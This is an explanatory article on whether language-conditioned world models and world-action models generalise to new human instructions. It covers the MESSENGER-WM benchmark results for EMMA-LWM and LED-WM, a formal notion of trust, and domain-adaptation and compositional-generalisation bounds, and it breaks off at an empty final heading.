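# Can language-conditioned world models be trusted with new human instructions?

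## What a language-conditioned world model is and what trusting it means

A world model is a learned model of how an environment behaves. It takes what has happened so far and an agent's next action, and predicts what follows, such as where objects will be, what reward the agent will collect, and whether the episode will end. A language-conditioned world model also takes text as input, so a person can change its predictions by writing a sentence. Such models have handled new combinations of familiar concepts on MESSENGER-WM, a benchmark based on a small grid-world game. Whether they stay reliable on instructions unlike those in training is an open question. It matters in practice because companies now build robots and simulators that work this way.

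The idea of a world model is older than the current technology. *World Models*, a survey of the field (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), describes an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations generated by its own neural network. The term has since broadened. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, it usually means a function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Elsewhere it can mean almost any general-purpose simulator, and researchers still argue over whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora qualify.

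The narrow sense is easier to write down. Let the true environment be a probability distribution over what comes next:

$$M(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the environment, $r$ is the reward, and $d$ is a signal that the episode has ended. The history $h_t$ holds everything up to step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action. A world model $M_\theta$ is a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that estimates this distribution. It needs the history because one camera frame rarely shows everything. For example, a cup behind a cereal box may be visible only in an earlier frame. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted steps that an agent can use to plan or practise.

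An ordinary world model learns from observations alone. If somebody waxes the kitchen floor, the robot has to slide about on it before the model catches up. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Guided World Models*, proposed telling it instead. They consider a family of environments that differ in some parameters $v$, such as which creature is hostile or how each one moves. The real environment responds to $v$. The model never receives $v$. It receives a manual $\ell$, a set of sentences describing how the things in that environment behave, and it has to make do with the sentences:

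$$M_\theta(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, \ell) \approx M(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, v)$$

Most of the problems come from substituting $\ell$ for $v$. The sentences may misdescribe the environment, or the model may link the words to the wrong objects or motions, which researchers call a grounding failure. The model may also ground the words correctly but predict the physics poorly. All three lead to wrong predictions, so an observer who sees only the prediction can't tell which one occurred.

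### Three designs

Those equations describe the manual-reading model. Zhang and colleagues illustrate its use with a robot whose owner adds to its world model the fact that the floor is slippery. The model now predicts that a fast turn with a full tray will end in a spill, though the owner has not requested anything. The robot then re-optimises its policies (a policy is the part of an agent that chooses actions) against the changed predictions and favours slower turns. The model learns this link between words and consequences by training on recorded trajectories, with their actions and rewards, each paired with the manual for its environment.

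Now suppose the owner asks for something: "put the cup on the shelf". This text gives no information about how cups behave. It picks out one future among the many that could follow from the present scene. A video model takes the request and the current camera image and generates the future in which the cup ends up on the shelf. A second network, the inverse-dynamics model, then works out which movements lead from each frame to the next. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, treat the pair as two functions, one feeding the other. With $W$ for the video model and $I$ for the inverse-dynamics model,

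$$o_t, \ell \;\xrightarrow{\;W\;}\; \hat{o}_{t+1} \qquad \text{and then} \qquad o_t, \hat{o}_{t+1} \;\xrightarrow{\;I\;}\; \hat{a}_t$$

where $o$ is an observation and the hats mark predictions. Two things in this notation matter later. $W$ takes no action as input, so it predicts what success would look like and not what a given movement would do; it is a world model only in the looser sense. And $I$ never receives the text. Whatever the system makes of the request has to show up in the predicted video, because the movements have no other source.

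The robotics company 1X (2026) runs this design on NEO, its humanoid home robot. Its 14-billion-parameter video generator learned first from web video, then from 900 hours of first-person human video and 70 hours of robot data. It takes 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video, and the inverse-dynamics model takes another second to extract the movements.

A world-action model folds the two jobs together and outputs actions as well as predicted observations. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, built one by joining a large video network to a smaller action network so that the two exchange information as they run. The order of work is adjustable: video first and actions to fit it, actions first and then the video, both at once, or the two decoupled. Every arrangement receives the instruction. Asked to put the cup on the shelf, such a model produces a short run of arm movements,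 with or without a video of what should follow. In the common layout that Zhao and colleagues describe, with $z_t$ standing for the internal features of the predicted future, $F$ for the part of the model that computes them and $A$ for the action network,

$$o_t, \ell \;\xrightarrow{\;F\;}\; z_t \qquad \text{and then} \qquad o_t, \ell, z_t \;\xrightarrow{\;A\;}\; \hat{a}_t$$

The text $\ell$ now appears twice. The action network $A$ receives it both directly and through the predicted future, so the movements can in principle follow one reading of the request while the video shows another.

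"World-action model" is a loose term too. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, also applies it to a video generator paired with a separate inverse-dynamics model. The name fits best when one model produces both the video and the actions.

### Why people want them

The main attraction of the manual-reading design is that one correction to the world model can be used to update every policy. Suppose a household robot has a policy for each of $m$ tasks and the floor changes. Instead of collecting new data for each policy, the robot needs only enough data to correct the model, and can then re-optimise all $m$ policies on imagined experience. Zhang and colleagues note that the amount of real data needed therefore doesn't grow with $m$. If the correction is a sentence, the robot needs no new real data. But a misread sentence about the floor affects every policy, including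 those for tasks the writer didn't have in mind.

The other attraction is that a person can check the plan before the agent acts. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent told to carry out a task in a place it has never seen. Before moving, it shows its supervisor a rollout, and the supervisor approves it or corrects the model in words. Such a check would have helped 1X, whose model, when prompted with "pull tissue", occasionally generated a video of NEO picking up the whole tissue box, a mistake anyone watching could have caught. When the company let the robot execute bad videos, the success rate was close to zero.

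But a supervisor can inspect a predicted future only if the model generates one, and in many world-action models this step is optional. *Kairos* (2026) lets users switch off video generation in deployment and keep only the actions, which saves computation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists several other models that can act without generating video. According to *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026), models that do predict a future usually use it only to generate actions.

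### Where such models are in use

The clearest working use is inside a company. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 into a driving simulator. Its engineers type prompts to change the weather or the time of day, or to put an elephant in the road, but passengers never write to it. Members of the public can type descriptions into Project Genie, which Google opened in May 2026 to adult subscribers of its most expensive AI plan worldwide. *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) still calls it an "experimental research prototype". Project Genie generates worlds to explore on a screen, so a misread prompt does little harm.

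Robots are further behind. NEO is on sale for about $20,000, but Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian magazine report from October, describes it as controlled by an operator in a VR headset. The 1X world model is a research result on the same hardware. Developers can download world-action models such as Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) and Runway's *Praxis-1* and put them on their own robots, but these are components, not finished products. The warehouse-robot company Nomagic already runs a vision-language-action model in live warehouses, according to *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026). That kind of model goes from images and text to actions and need not predict the future, so its record bears on world models only by analogy.

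### Five kinds of new instruction

"New" covers several different things, and a model can manage one and fail at another.

1. *New wording of a known request.* The manuals in MESSENGER-WM refer to the same object as a "plane", a "jet" or an "airliner". A model that had met only the first two would face new wording in the third. Nothing about the world has changed.
2. *A new combination of known concepts.* In training, the mage always chases the player; at test time the manual describes a mage that flees. Zhang and colleagues call an environment compositionally novel when every component of $v$ appeared somewhere in training but the whole vector never did.
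3. *A new concept or word.* "The Ziff, which is chasing the player, is extremely hostile." A person who watches the scene and knows what chasing is can work out which creature is the Ziff, and can then imagine a Ziff running away. The sentence alone does not settle what a Ziff looks like.
4. *A new task.* Almost all of NEO's robot training data consists of picking things up and putting them down. "Scrub the dish" asks for a motion outside it. When 1X tried this request, versions of its model trained without first-person human video misinterpreted the instruction and never succeeded.
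5. *A request that is ambiguous, false or impossible.* There are two cups on the table and the owner asks for "the cup". Or the manual describes a dry floor as slippery, or there is no shelf.

For new wording and new combinations, the training data already contains the knowledge the model needs, and the difficulty is in applying it in the right place. A new word or task requires additional evidence from the scene or knowledge from earlier, broader training, such as training on web video. If a request is ambiguous, false or impossible, the system should ask, decline or point out the conflict, even if it understands the language perfectly. A video generator that can only output videos of success can't do any of these, so another part of the system has to.

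Real instructions also mix these kinds. For example, "Stick the mug thing up with the others" combines unfamiliar wording, a vague noun and a location that depends on where the other mugs are.

### Trust as a testable claim

Asking whether a model "really understands" an instruction leads nowhere that a test can follow. A more useful notion of trust has two parts. For a stated deployment population, meaning the set of users, instructions and conditions the claim is about, the failure rate lies below a stated bound, and most misunderstandings come to light before they do harm. With $D$ for the population and $\varepsilon$ for the bound,

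$$P_D(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_D(\text{noticed before harm} \mid \text{misunderstanding}) \ge c, \quad c > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A failure occurs when the person does not get the right response to an instruction. If a robot is asked to bring a cup, dropping it is a failure, but asking "which cup?" when there are two is not. Refusing a clear and feasible request is also a failure; otherwise a robot that refused everything would score perfectly. A misunderstanding is a failure in which the system predicts or pursues something other than what the person meant. It counts even if somebody catches it, since the person has to start again, but a caught misunderstanding does far less damage.

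The second condition distinguishes between a cup that slips from the gripper and a cup that goes into the oven, which the failure rate alone would count as the same event. With 1,000 instructions, a bound of 2 per cent and a catch rate of 90 per cent (figures chosen only for the arithmetic), the system may fail about 20 times. If all of those failures are misunderstandings, about two get past all the checks. Whether two is acceptable depends on whether the robot is carrying laundry or boiling water, so whoever makes the claim has to state $\varepsilon$ and $c$ and defend them for the use in question.

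People tend to leave $D$ unstated. A low failure rate on weather prompts written by Waymo's engineers is no evidence of a low rate on what families say to a robot in their kitchens, because the two populations are different. The conditions also include who, if anyone, reviews the predicted videos. If a supervisor reviews every video, the catch rate measures the model and the supervisor together, and it can fall sharply when the supervisor stops looking or the developer turns the video off to save time.

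## The synthetic benchmark and what models achieved on it

The clearest evidence that a world model can follow unfamiliar text comes from a small video game called MESSENGER. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduced the game to test whether an agent can learn what words refer to. On a 10-by-10 grid, the player must pick up a message and carry it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Picking up the message scores 0.5 points and delivering it scores 1 more, for a maximum of 1.5. The player loses a point and the game ends if they touch the enemy or reach the goal without the message.

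In the version used most here, three entities share the grid with the player. Each has one of twelve identities (bird, dog, fish, scientist, queen, thief, airplane, robot, ship, mage, sword or orb), one of three roles (message, goal or enemy) and one of three movement patterns (chasing the player, fleeing or staying put). Roles and movements change from game to game. A dog that carried the message in one game may be the enemy in the next, even if the opening screen looks the same. The player has to read the manual, which has one sentence for each entity, to learn the dog's role without touching it.

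The grid shows entities as symbols, and nothing links the airplane's symbol to the words "plane" or "jet". A model has to learn those links in training from how the symbols move and which rewards follow. Hanjie and colleagues deliberately made this harder by having some entities appear only together. If the mage, the orb and the sword always appear in the same game, the word "mage" occurs equally often with all three symbols, so counting co-occurrences can't show which symbol it refers to. The agent has to run into one of them and observe the result.

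### Where the sentences came from

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the manuals in two rounds. The first round produced 82 templates with blanks for the entity, the role and an adjective. Hanjie and colleagues had three synonyms for each blank, so one template could state the same fact in 27 ways. In the second round, workers paraphrased the filled-in sentences, which gave 5,316 descriptions with a vocabulary of 1,125 words. The researchers left the typos in. One worker wrote about a fleeing "plan", and a reader has to work out from the other sentences that this is the plane.

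People wrote these descriptions, but each worker was rewording a prompt that already contained the right facts, so the writing is less varied than it looks. Hanjie and colleagues put 2,863 descriptions in the training set, 1,227 in the validation set and 1,226 in the test set. They split the data by sentence, so the same words can appear in both training and test. There are twelve entities with three prompted synonyms each. If the synonyms were spread evenly, each would appear in about 80 training sentences, so most of the synonyms in the test set almost certainly appear in training too.

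A side experiment also suggests that the ordinary test sentences use mostly familiar words. Hanjie and colleagues wrote extra test sentences from templates, using names for the entities that had not appeared in training. Their agent won 75 per cent of games with these sentences, against 85 per cent on the ordinary test. That agent has no world model, so this is evidence by analogy. They would have had little need for the extra test if the ordinary one already relied on unseen synonyms. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) lists novel synonyms and paraphrases as a feature of every test set, but "new sentences made of mostly familiar words" is probably a fairer description.

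### New combinations of familiar parts

Zhang and colleagues turned the game into a test of prediction, MESSENGER-WM. For training they recorded 101,376 playthroughs of 1,536 different games. Scripted players generated them, some trying to win and others walking straight into the enemy, so the data contains plenty of failure. There are three test sets:

- **NewCombo** brings together three identities that never shared a training game. Each keeps a role and movement pattern it had in training.
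- **NewAttr** uses a familiar trio, but each member has a new role, a new movement pattern or both.
- **NewAll** combines the two difficulties: an unfamiliar trio whose members also have new attributes.

The number of possible games is easy to work out. There are 220 ways to choose three identities from twelve, 6 ways to hand out the three roles, and 27 ways to give each entity one of three movement patterns:

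$$\binom{12}{3} \times 3! \times 3^3 = 220 \times 6 \times 27 = 35{,}640$$

If the rules allow every assignment, the training set covers 4.3 per cent of the games. A model that handles each entity separately has far less to learn than the full set of games, because only 108 combinations of identity, role and movement exist. These are built from just 18 values (twelve identities, three roles and three movements), all of which appear in training. Adding another value would create many more possible games but give such a model only one more value to learn.

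A model benefits from this only if it distinguishes the entities and matches each sentence to the right one, which the training data does not require. For instance, the mage never stands still in the training games, so a model can do well there by learning that mages move and ignoring the manual's description of them.

### How EMMA matches sentences to entities

EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention) is a mechanism that Hanjie and colleagues built for their action-choosing agent. Zhang and colleagues put a variant of it into a world model, which they called EMMA-LWM. Suppose the manual reads as follows, in a simplified form of an example from the benchmark:

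- The ferry coming at you is an enemy.
- The plane running away has the message.
- The researcher stays put and is the goal.

A pretrained language model, BERT, turns word $i$ of sentence $n$ into a vector $t_{n,i}$. EMMA then makes two summaries of each sentence. The key $k_n$ captures which entity the sentence is about, and the value $v_n$ captures what the sentence says about it. In the original version,

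$$k_n = \sum_i \alpha_{n,i}\,(W_k t_{n,i} + b_k), \qquad v_n = \sum_i \beta_{n,i}\,(W_v t_{n,i} + b_v)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and sum to one over the words of a sentence. After training, $\alpha$ is large for "ferry", while $\beta$ is large for words such as "coming" and "enemy". Nobody labels those words by hand. The model learns the weights because they improve its predictions (or, in the original agent, its rewards).

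Next comes the lookup. The ferry's symbol on the grid has its own learned vector, the query $q_e$. EMMA compares it with all three keys and mixes the values according to how well they match:

$$\gamma_{e,n} = \frac{\exp(q_e \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j}\exp(q_e \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad x_e = \sum_n \gamma_{e,n}\, v_n$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. With illustrative scaled match scores of 4 for the ferry sentence and 0 for the other two, 96 per cent of the ferry's description comes from the right sentence. If the score of 4 drops to 1, the share falls to 58 per cent, and the description mixes running away with standing still.

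EMMA-LWM adds $x_e$ to the ferry's token and passes the token, along with all entities' positions and the player's moves, to a Transformer that predicts what happens next. The Transformer has no other access to the manual. It receives a ferry already tagged as hostile and approaching. If the next manual describes a fleeing ferry, the same lookup gives the ferry a different tag, and the Transformer's training included many other entities that flee.

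An ordinary Transformer uses cross-attention instead, which lets any part of the predicted game draw on any word in the manual. It could learn the same two-step lookup or a shortcut that fits the training games equally well, such as predicting that the mage always moves. Nothing in its design steers training towards the lookup, so which solution it learns depends on its random initial weights. Zhang and colleagues trained each model from five random seeds. In some runs the ordinary Transformer matched EMMA-LWM, and in others it did as badly as a model with no manual. They suggest this may be because its attention mechanism is not biased strongly enough towards solutions that generalise.

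Even EMMA-LWM did not generalise with the default starting weights in PyTorch, the software Zhang and colleagues used, so they borrowed a different scheme for setting the weights from another project and applied it to every model. With that scheme, only EMMA-LWM and a version with a perfect parser did well consistently across random seeds.

### How accurate the predictions are

To test simulation, Zhang and colleagues start a model from the first state of a real game, feed it the moves that the real player made, and let it predict until it declares the game over. They then compare the imagined game with the real one. The distance error is the average gap between the real and imagined distances from the player to an entity:

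$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left| \delta^{\text{real}}_{t} - \delta^{\text{imag}}_{t} \right|$$

where $\delta_t$ is that distance at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the shorter game. If the real ferry closes in and the imagined one sits still, the error grows with every step. The other two measures are precisions: of all the non-zero rewards a model predicts, how many are right, and the same for its predicted endings. On NewAll the results were:

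| Model | Distance error (lower is better) | Reward precision | Ending precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | 3.00 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT finds the entity names | 2.89 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary Transformer | 1.68 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| EMMA-LWM | 1.29 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Perfect parser | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Giving a model the manual clearly helps. In one NewAll game, a whale carries the message and chases the player, while a queen stands still as the goal. The model without a manual misidentified the whale as an enemy and predicted that the game would end when the player touched it. EMMA-LWM predicted the roles and movements correctly. On a separate measure, predicting the next step of real games, EMMA-LWM did better after seeing one step than the model without a manual did after a third of the game.

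EMMA-LWM is the best learned model in the comparison, but about three in ten of the rewards it predicts are wrong. This figure is based on precision, which leaves out rewards the model failed to predict, so the full error rate could be higher.

Misreading the descriptions seems to account for the smaller share of EMMA-LWM's mistakes. The model with the perfect parser, which replaces each sentence with its bare content, such as "mage fleeing goal", still gets 23 per cent of its predicted rewards wrong. Some of that error comes from randomness in the game, and the rest presumably comes from poor prediction of motion and from mistakes that build up over a long rollout. The comparison with EMMA-LWM is rough because the models were trained separately.

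EMMA-LWM has more trouble with new attributes than with new combinations of entities. Its reward precision is 0.88 on NewCombo, where familiar entities keep their attributes but appear in new combinations. Precision falls to 0.69 on NewAttr, where a familiar trio has new attributes, such as a mage that now runs away. It stays at about that level on NewAll, where both the combinations and the attributes are new.

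The May 2023 version of ChatGPT correctly named all three entities in 88 per cent of the NewAll games, yet the world model that relied on it barely beat the one with no manual. Parsing mistakes in the other 12 per cent of games can't explain such a small improvement. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model learns better when it works out the identity words and the attribute words together. A current language model would surely parse these sentences more accurately, but that alone might not help much.

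### Agents that learn from imagined games

Nguyen and Lee asked whether an agent that learns with a language-conditioned world model plays unfamiliar games well. Their LED-WM (Language-aware Encoder for Dreamer World Model) starts from DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns a world model by playing and then trains its policy on rollouts from that model. They replaced DreamerV3's observation encoder with one that matches each entity to a sentence, much as EMMA does.

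The main addition is that an entity can match a sentence by its movement as well as its name. For entity $i$ at position $p_i^t$ and the player at $p_a^t$, LED-WM computes

$$D_i^t = \frac{p_i^t - p_a^t}{\lVert p_i^t - p_a^t \rVert} \cdot \frac{p_i^t - p_i^{t-1}}{\lVert p_i^t - p_i^{t-1} \rVert}$$

The first factor points from the player to the entity, and the second gives the entity's direction of travel. Their product is near 1 for an entity that flees and near −1 for one that chases. The query includes the history of these values and the entity's symbol. This feature suits MESSENGER very well, perhaps too well, because it was designed by hand to detect the movements that the manuals describe. An entity that circled the player would score near zero, so a game with circling entities would need another feature.

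Nguyen and Lee also removed the part of DreamerV3 that reconstructs observations, because they found that it hurt generalisation. LED-WM therefore predicts rewards, episode endings and its own internal features, but not future observations that a person could inspect.

On MESSENGER-WM the agent averaged 1.31 points on NewCombo, 1.15 on NewAttr and 1.16 on NewAll, out of a possible 1.5. Nguyen and Lee list three possible totals for a game: 1.5 for a win, and −0.5 or −1 for a loss. If every game ends in one of these, the NewAll score implies a win rate $w$ of

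$$\frac{1.16+0.5}{1.5+0.5} = 0.83 \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1.16+1}{1.5+1} \approx 0.86$$

so the agent loses roughly one game in six or seven. The best policy trained with EMMA-LWM scored 0.62 on NewAll, in an experiment where an agent discusses its plans with a simulated human. The improvement looks large, but the two agents learned differently. LED-WM's agent practised for 10 million steps in the training games, while the EMMA-LWM policies started from scratch and learned from expert advice inside imagined versions of the test games. Nor did Nguyen and Lee measure distance error or reward precision, so nobody can tell from these scores whether LED-WM predicts the games more accurately than EMMA-LWM.

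Results on the original MESSENGER are much less even. In stage S2, every training game has exactly one chaser, one fleer and one entity that stays put, while the test games can have any mix, such as three chasers. LED-WM won 51.6 per cent of the test games. It won 96.6 per cent on S2-dev, which has new games but keeps the one-of-each pattern. In both cases the manual describes each movement, and the agent had seen all three movements in training, but never two chasers at once. MESSENGER-WM includes such mixes in its training games, which is probably a large part of why LED-WM does so much better there.

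Agents without a world model have done better on S2, though that too is evidence only by analogy. Nguyen and Lee cite a win rate of 76 per cent for one called CRL, which has a specific mechanism to counter misleading patterns in the training data. The original EMMA agent won 85 per cent of games after training on an easier stage first. Nguyen and Lee's comparison gives it 95 per cent, but Hanjie and colleagues report that figure for training games. The comparison with LED-WM isn't quite fair, because the EMMA agent had 64 steps to finish a game and LED-WM had 32, though the shorter limit did LED-WM little harm on S2-dev.

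The hardest stage, S3, has five entities, some of which share a name. For example, one mage may be the goal and another an enemy, and the player can tell them apart only by how they move. The manual also has a sixth sentence, about something that isn't on the grid. LED-WM won about 35 per cent of these games. Human experts won 84 per cent, but they saw the entities' names on the screen, so they didn't have to learn what the symbols meant.

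Nguyen and Lee then let the agent practise in imagined games before it plays a new one. LED-WM generates 60 of these games from the manual and the opening position. If the policy's average score in them falls below a threshold, the policy trains for 2,000 steps on further imagined games. This practice should help if the world model has interpreted the manual correctly.

It helped a little, raising the average score from 1.4478 to 1.4513 on S2-dev, where there was hardly any room to improve, and from −0.11 to −0.01 on S3. The −0.01 figure varied by 0.12 across training runs. Nguyen and Lee take the gains as a sign that the world model generalises, but concede that the gains are limited. Puzzlingly, the stated 95 per cent interval for the improvement on S2-dev, 0.014 to 0.019, doesn't include the 0.0035 difference between the two averages. Nguyen and Lee report no such result for S2, where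 it would have been most informative.

The procedure also has a weakness because it uses the world model to determine whether the policy needs practice. If the model misinterprets the manual and predicts easy wins, the agent skips practice in the very games where the model is wrong. Even if the agent does practise, it practises for the wrong game.

### Fitting the training games is not enough

Lin, Du and colleagues (2023) describe Dynalang, an earlier language-conditioned world model, in *Learning to Model the World with Language*. Dynalang receives one image and one word fragment at each step and is trained to predict the image and text that come next. It has no special mechanism for matching sentences to entities. It learned the S3 training games better than the other agents they tried, including EMMA, but they reported only training performance on MESSENGER, so these results don't show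 how well it handles new games.

Nguyen and Lee retrained Dynalang from the published code and tested it on new games. They report win rates of 0.03 on S1 (the easiest stage, where nothing moves), 0.04 on S2 and 0.03 on S3. These are probably fractions, meaning 3 or 4 per cent, but the same table gives the other agents' rates as percentages, so this isn't certain. An agent that moves at random wins 7.8 per cent of S1 games and about 2 per cent on the other stages, according to Hanjie and colleagues, so on either reading Dynalang played at roughly the level of chance or below it.

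A model called Reader did generalise, in a game that tests a different skill. In Read to Fight Monsters, the agent gets a goal, such as defeating a certain team, and a manual that lists which monsters belong to the team and which items beat them. The agent may have to work out that its target is the jinn, that this jinn is a fire monster, and that "gleaming" items beat fire, so it should pick up the gleaming sword. The test games use assignments that did not appear in training. *Reader* (Dainese, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) combines a world model with a search through possible futures. With equal training data, it beat the leading agent without a world model on all eight versions of the game.

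But the entities in that game appear on the grid as the same words that the manual uses, so Reader doesn't have to discover which symbol is the jinn. Reader also makes narrower use of the text, which informs its predictions of reward but not its predictions of how the monsters move.

LED-WM's results, from November 2025, appear to be the latest on MESSENGER-WM. Related work has moved to richer settings. *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a world model trained on 18 simulated robot-arm tasks and tested on nine others, which recombine known verbs and objects or mix them with unknown ones. *Tiresias* (2026) introduces a benchmark with four domains and an agent that scores 63 on data from familiar sources and 51 on data from new ones. On that benchmark, adding language to an existing world model raised its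 planning score by only 3 points on familiar sources and 2 on new ones. However, the instructions in the new-source test are not necessarily new. Zidan and colleagues conclude in their survey that researchers often claim compositional generalisation but seldom demonstrate it rigorously.

### Which new instructions the game covers

MESSENGER-WM mainly tests new combinations, and it tests them well. It only partly tests new wording, because the test paraphrases are new but use mostly familiar vocabulary.

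The benchmark tests no new concepts or tasks. Every test game uses the same twelve identities, three roles and three movements as the training games. The player always delivers a message, and the manual describes only the environment. A high score is therefore not direct evidence of how a model would handle requests such as "put the cup on the shelf".

MESSENGER-WM also has no manuals that are false, incomplete or contradictory. Hanjie and colleagues tested a few variations on the original game with their EMMA agent, which does not predict future states. When they deleted a random sentence from the manual, the agent's win rate on S2 fell from 85 to 33 per cent, even though a player can often infer the missing role from the other two. They also trained the agent with some negated sentences, such as one stating that the mage is not the message. It then won 59 per cent of test games, but results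 varied widely across the three training runs, with a spread of 33 points.

MESSENGER-WM also supplies the exact position and identity of each entity in a separate layer of the input, so its models need to do little visual recognition. Zhang and colleagues left extracting this information from images to future work, and they write that their grid worlds "severely underrepresent the real world". A robot in a kitchen has to find the cup in a camera image before it can connect any sentence to it.

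## What a benchmark score implies about other instructions

A household gives its robot many kinds of instruction, and the robot's overall failure rate depends on the mix. Let $p_k$ be the share of instructions of kind $k$ in the deployment population $D$, and let $r_k$ be the failure rate on that kind. Then

$$P_D(\text{failure}) = \sum_k p_k\, r_k$$

The figures in this example are illustrative:

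| Kind of instruction | Share | Failure rate | Contribution to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar requests, some in new words | 60% | 5% | 3.0 points |
| New combinations of known concepts | 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| New concepts and tasks | 10% | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Ambiguous, false or impossible requests | 5% | 80% | 4.0 points |
| All instructions | 100% | | 14.5% |

A benchmark made up only of new combinations, which are most of what MESSENGER-WM tests, would show a failure rate of 10 per cent, but the household would see a rate of 14.5 per cent. The last two kinds of instruction make up 15 per cent of the household's instructions and 62 per cent of the failures, so even a model that never failed on new combinations would still fail 12 per cent of the time.

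If the developer knows nothing about the other three kinds, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.5 per cent (if none of those instructions fail) to 77.5 per cent (if all of them do). The rate also depends on how common each kind is. In a household with twice as many new concepts and tasks, and correspondingly fewer familiar requests, the same robot fails 19 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that new combinations in the benchmark are as hard as new combinations in the home. A mage that flees and a kettle that belongs on the bookshelf are both new combinations, but it's hard to see why a model should fail on both at the same rate.

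### A bound on the error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far a model's error can rise when it moves from one population to another. Their example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. Call the population where somebody has measured the error the source, $S$, and the population where people will use the model the target, $T$. For any model $h$ in a class of models $\mathcal{H}$,

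$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The benchmark estimates the first term on the right, the source error. The second term, half the divergence between the populations, is the largest gap between how often any two models in the class disagree on source inputs and how often the same two disagree on target inputs. If two models give the same answers on almost every benchmark game but disagree on half of all household requests, this term is close to 0.5 or higher. The developer can't tell from the benchmark score which of the two models they have.

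Estimating the divergence requires real instructions from the target population, but not their correct answers. A researcher mixes these instructions with benchmark instructions and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. It could easily tell sentences about hostile ferries from requests about cups, for example. With perfect separation, the second term typically reaches 1 and the bound permits any error rate. The model may still do well in the home, but its benchmark score doesn't guarantee it.

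The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class can achieve on both populations. If "put the cup away" means on the shelf in the benchmark but in the dishwasher in the home, and nothing in the input shows which applies, no single model can get both right, and $\lambda$ is large. Estimating $\lambda$ requires target instructions labeled with the right responses, and a developer who had enough of those could measure the failure rate directly.

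Ben-David and colleagues proved the bound for yes-or-no classification, not for rollouts. Their full version also adds a term for sampling error. This term is about 1.8, more than the largest possible error rate, with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each population, 95 per cent confidence and a class whose VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility) is 100. Large neural networks are far more flexible than such a class. The bound is therefore mostly useful for identifying what a developer would have to know.

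### When a model must generalise to new combinations

Stronger guarantees are possible if the new inputs recombine familiar parts in a known way. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, describe such data as

$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

Each function $\varphi_k$ produces one component, and the rule $C$ combines them. In their example, the components are two small shapes and $C$ lays one over the other on a black canvas. They proved that a model which fits the training data perfectly is also right about every new combination if, apart from some technical assumptions, three conditions hold:

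- Every component in the test appeared somewhere in training.
- The model uses the same rule of combination as the real process.
- The training combinations vary enough to reveal each component fully. If one shape always covers part of the other, the model never learns what the hidden part looks like.

In an experiment by Wiedemer and colleagues, the training images covered every shape and position, but only in a narrow set of pairings. A model with the overlay rule built in scored 0.957 on familiar pairings and 0.951 on all pairings, where 1 is perfect. A model without the rule scored 0.948 on familiar pairings and −0.5 on all pairings, which is worse than guessing the average image every time. When the researchers left a range of positions out of the training data, the model with the rule failed in exactly that range.

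These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since one variant of the model broke the third and still generalised. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, with a computer-checked proof. The model's steps must match the structure of the task, and each internal representation must keep all the distinctions that matter and no others. The proof of necessity assumes that generalisation can be guaranteed only if every input to every component appeared in training, or something equivalent. This assumption is reasonable, but it already contains much of the conclusion.

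MESSENGER-WM nearly meets the conditions. Its test games contain no new components, its attributes are independent of one another and belong to one entity each, and EMMA has much of the matching rule built in. But the training games leave out some pairings, such as a mage that stands still. The Transformer also still has to learn how entities interact, and randomness in the game makes a perfect fit impossible. Neither theorem bounds the error when the conditions almost hold, so EMMA-LWM's wrong reward predictions don't contradict either theorem.

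Open human language meets none of the three conditions. People keep using words that were not in the model's training data. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that the rule of combination is unknown for language and that a model would have to learn it. A robot that has been trained to open drawers and lift jars has training data for both words in "open the jar", but it has never made the twisting motion. The instruction looks like a new combination of known concepts, but it contains a new component that can't be identified from the wording.

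### How much coverage is enough

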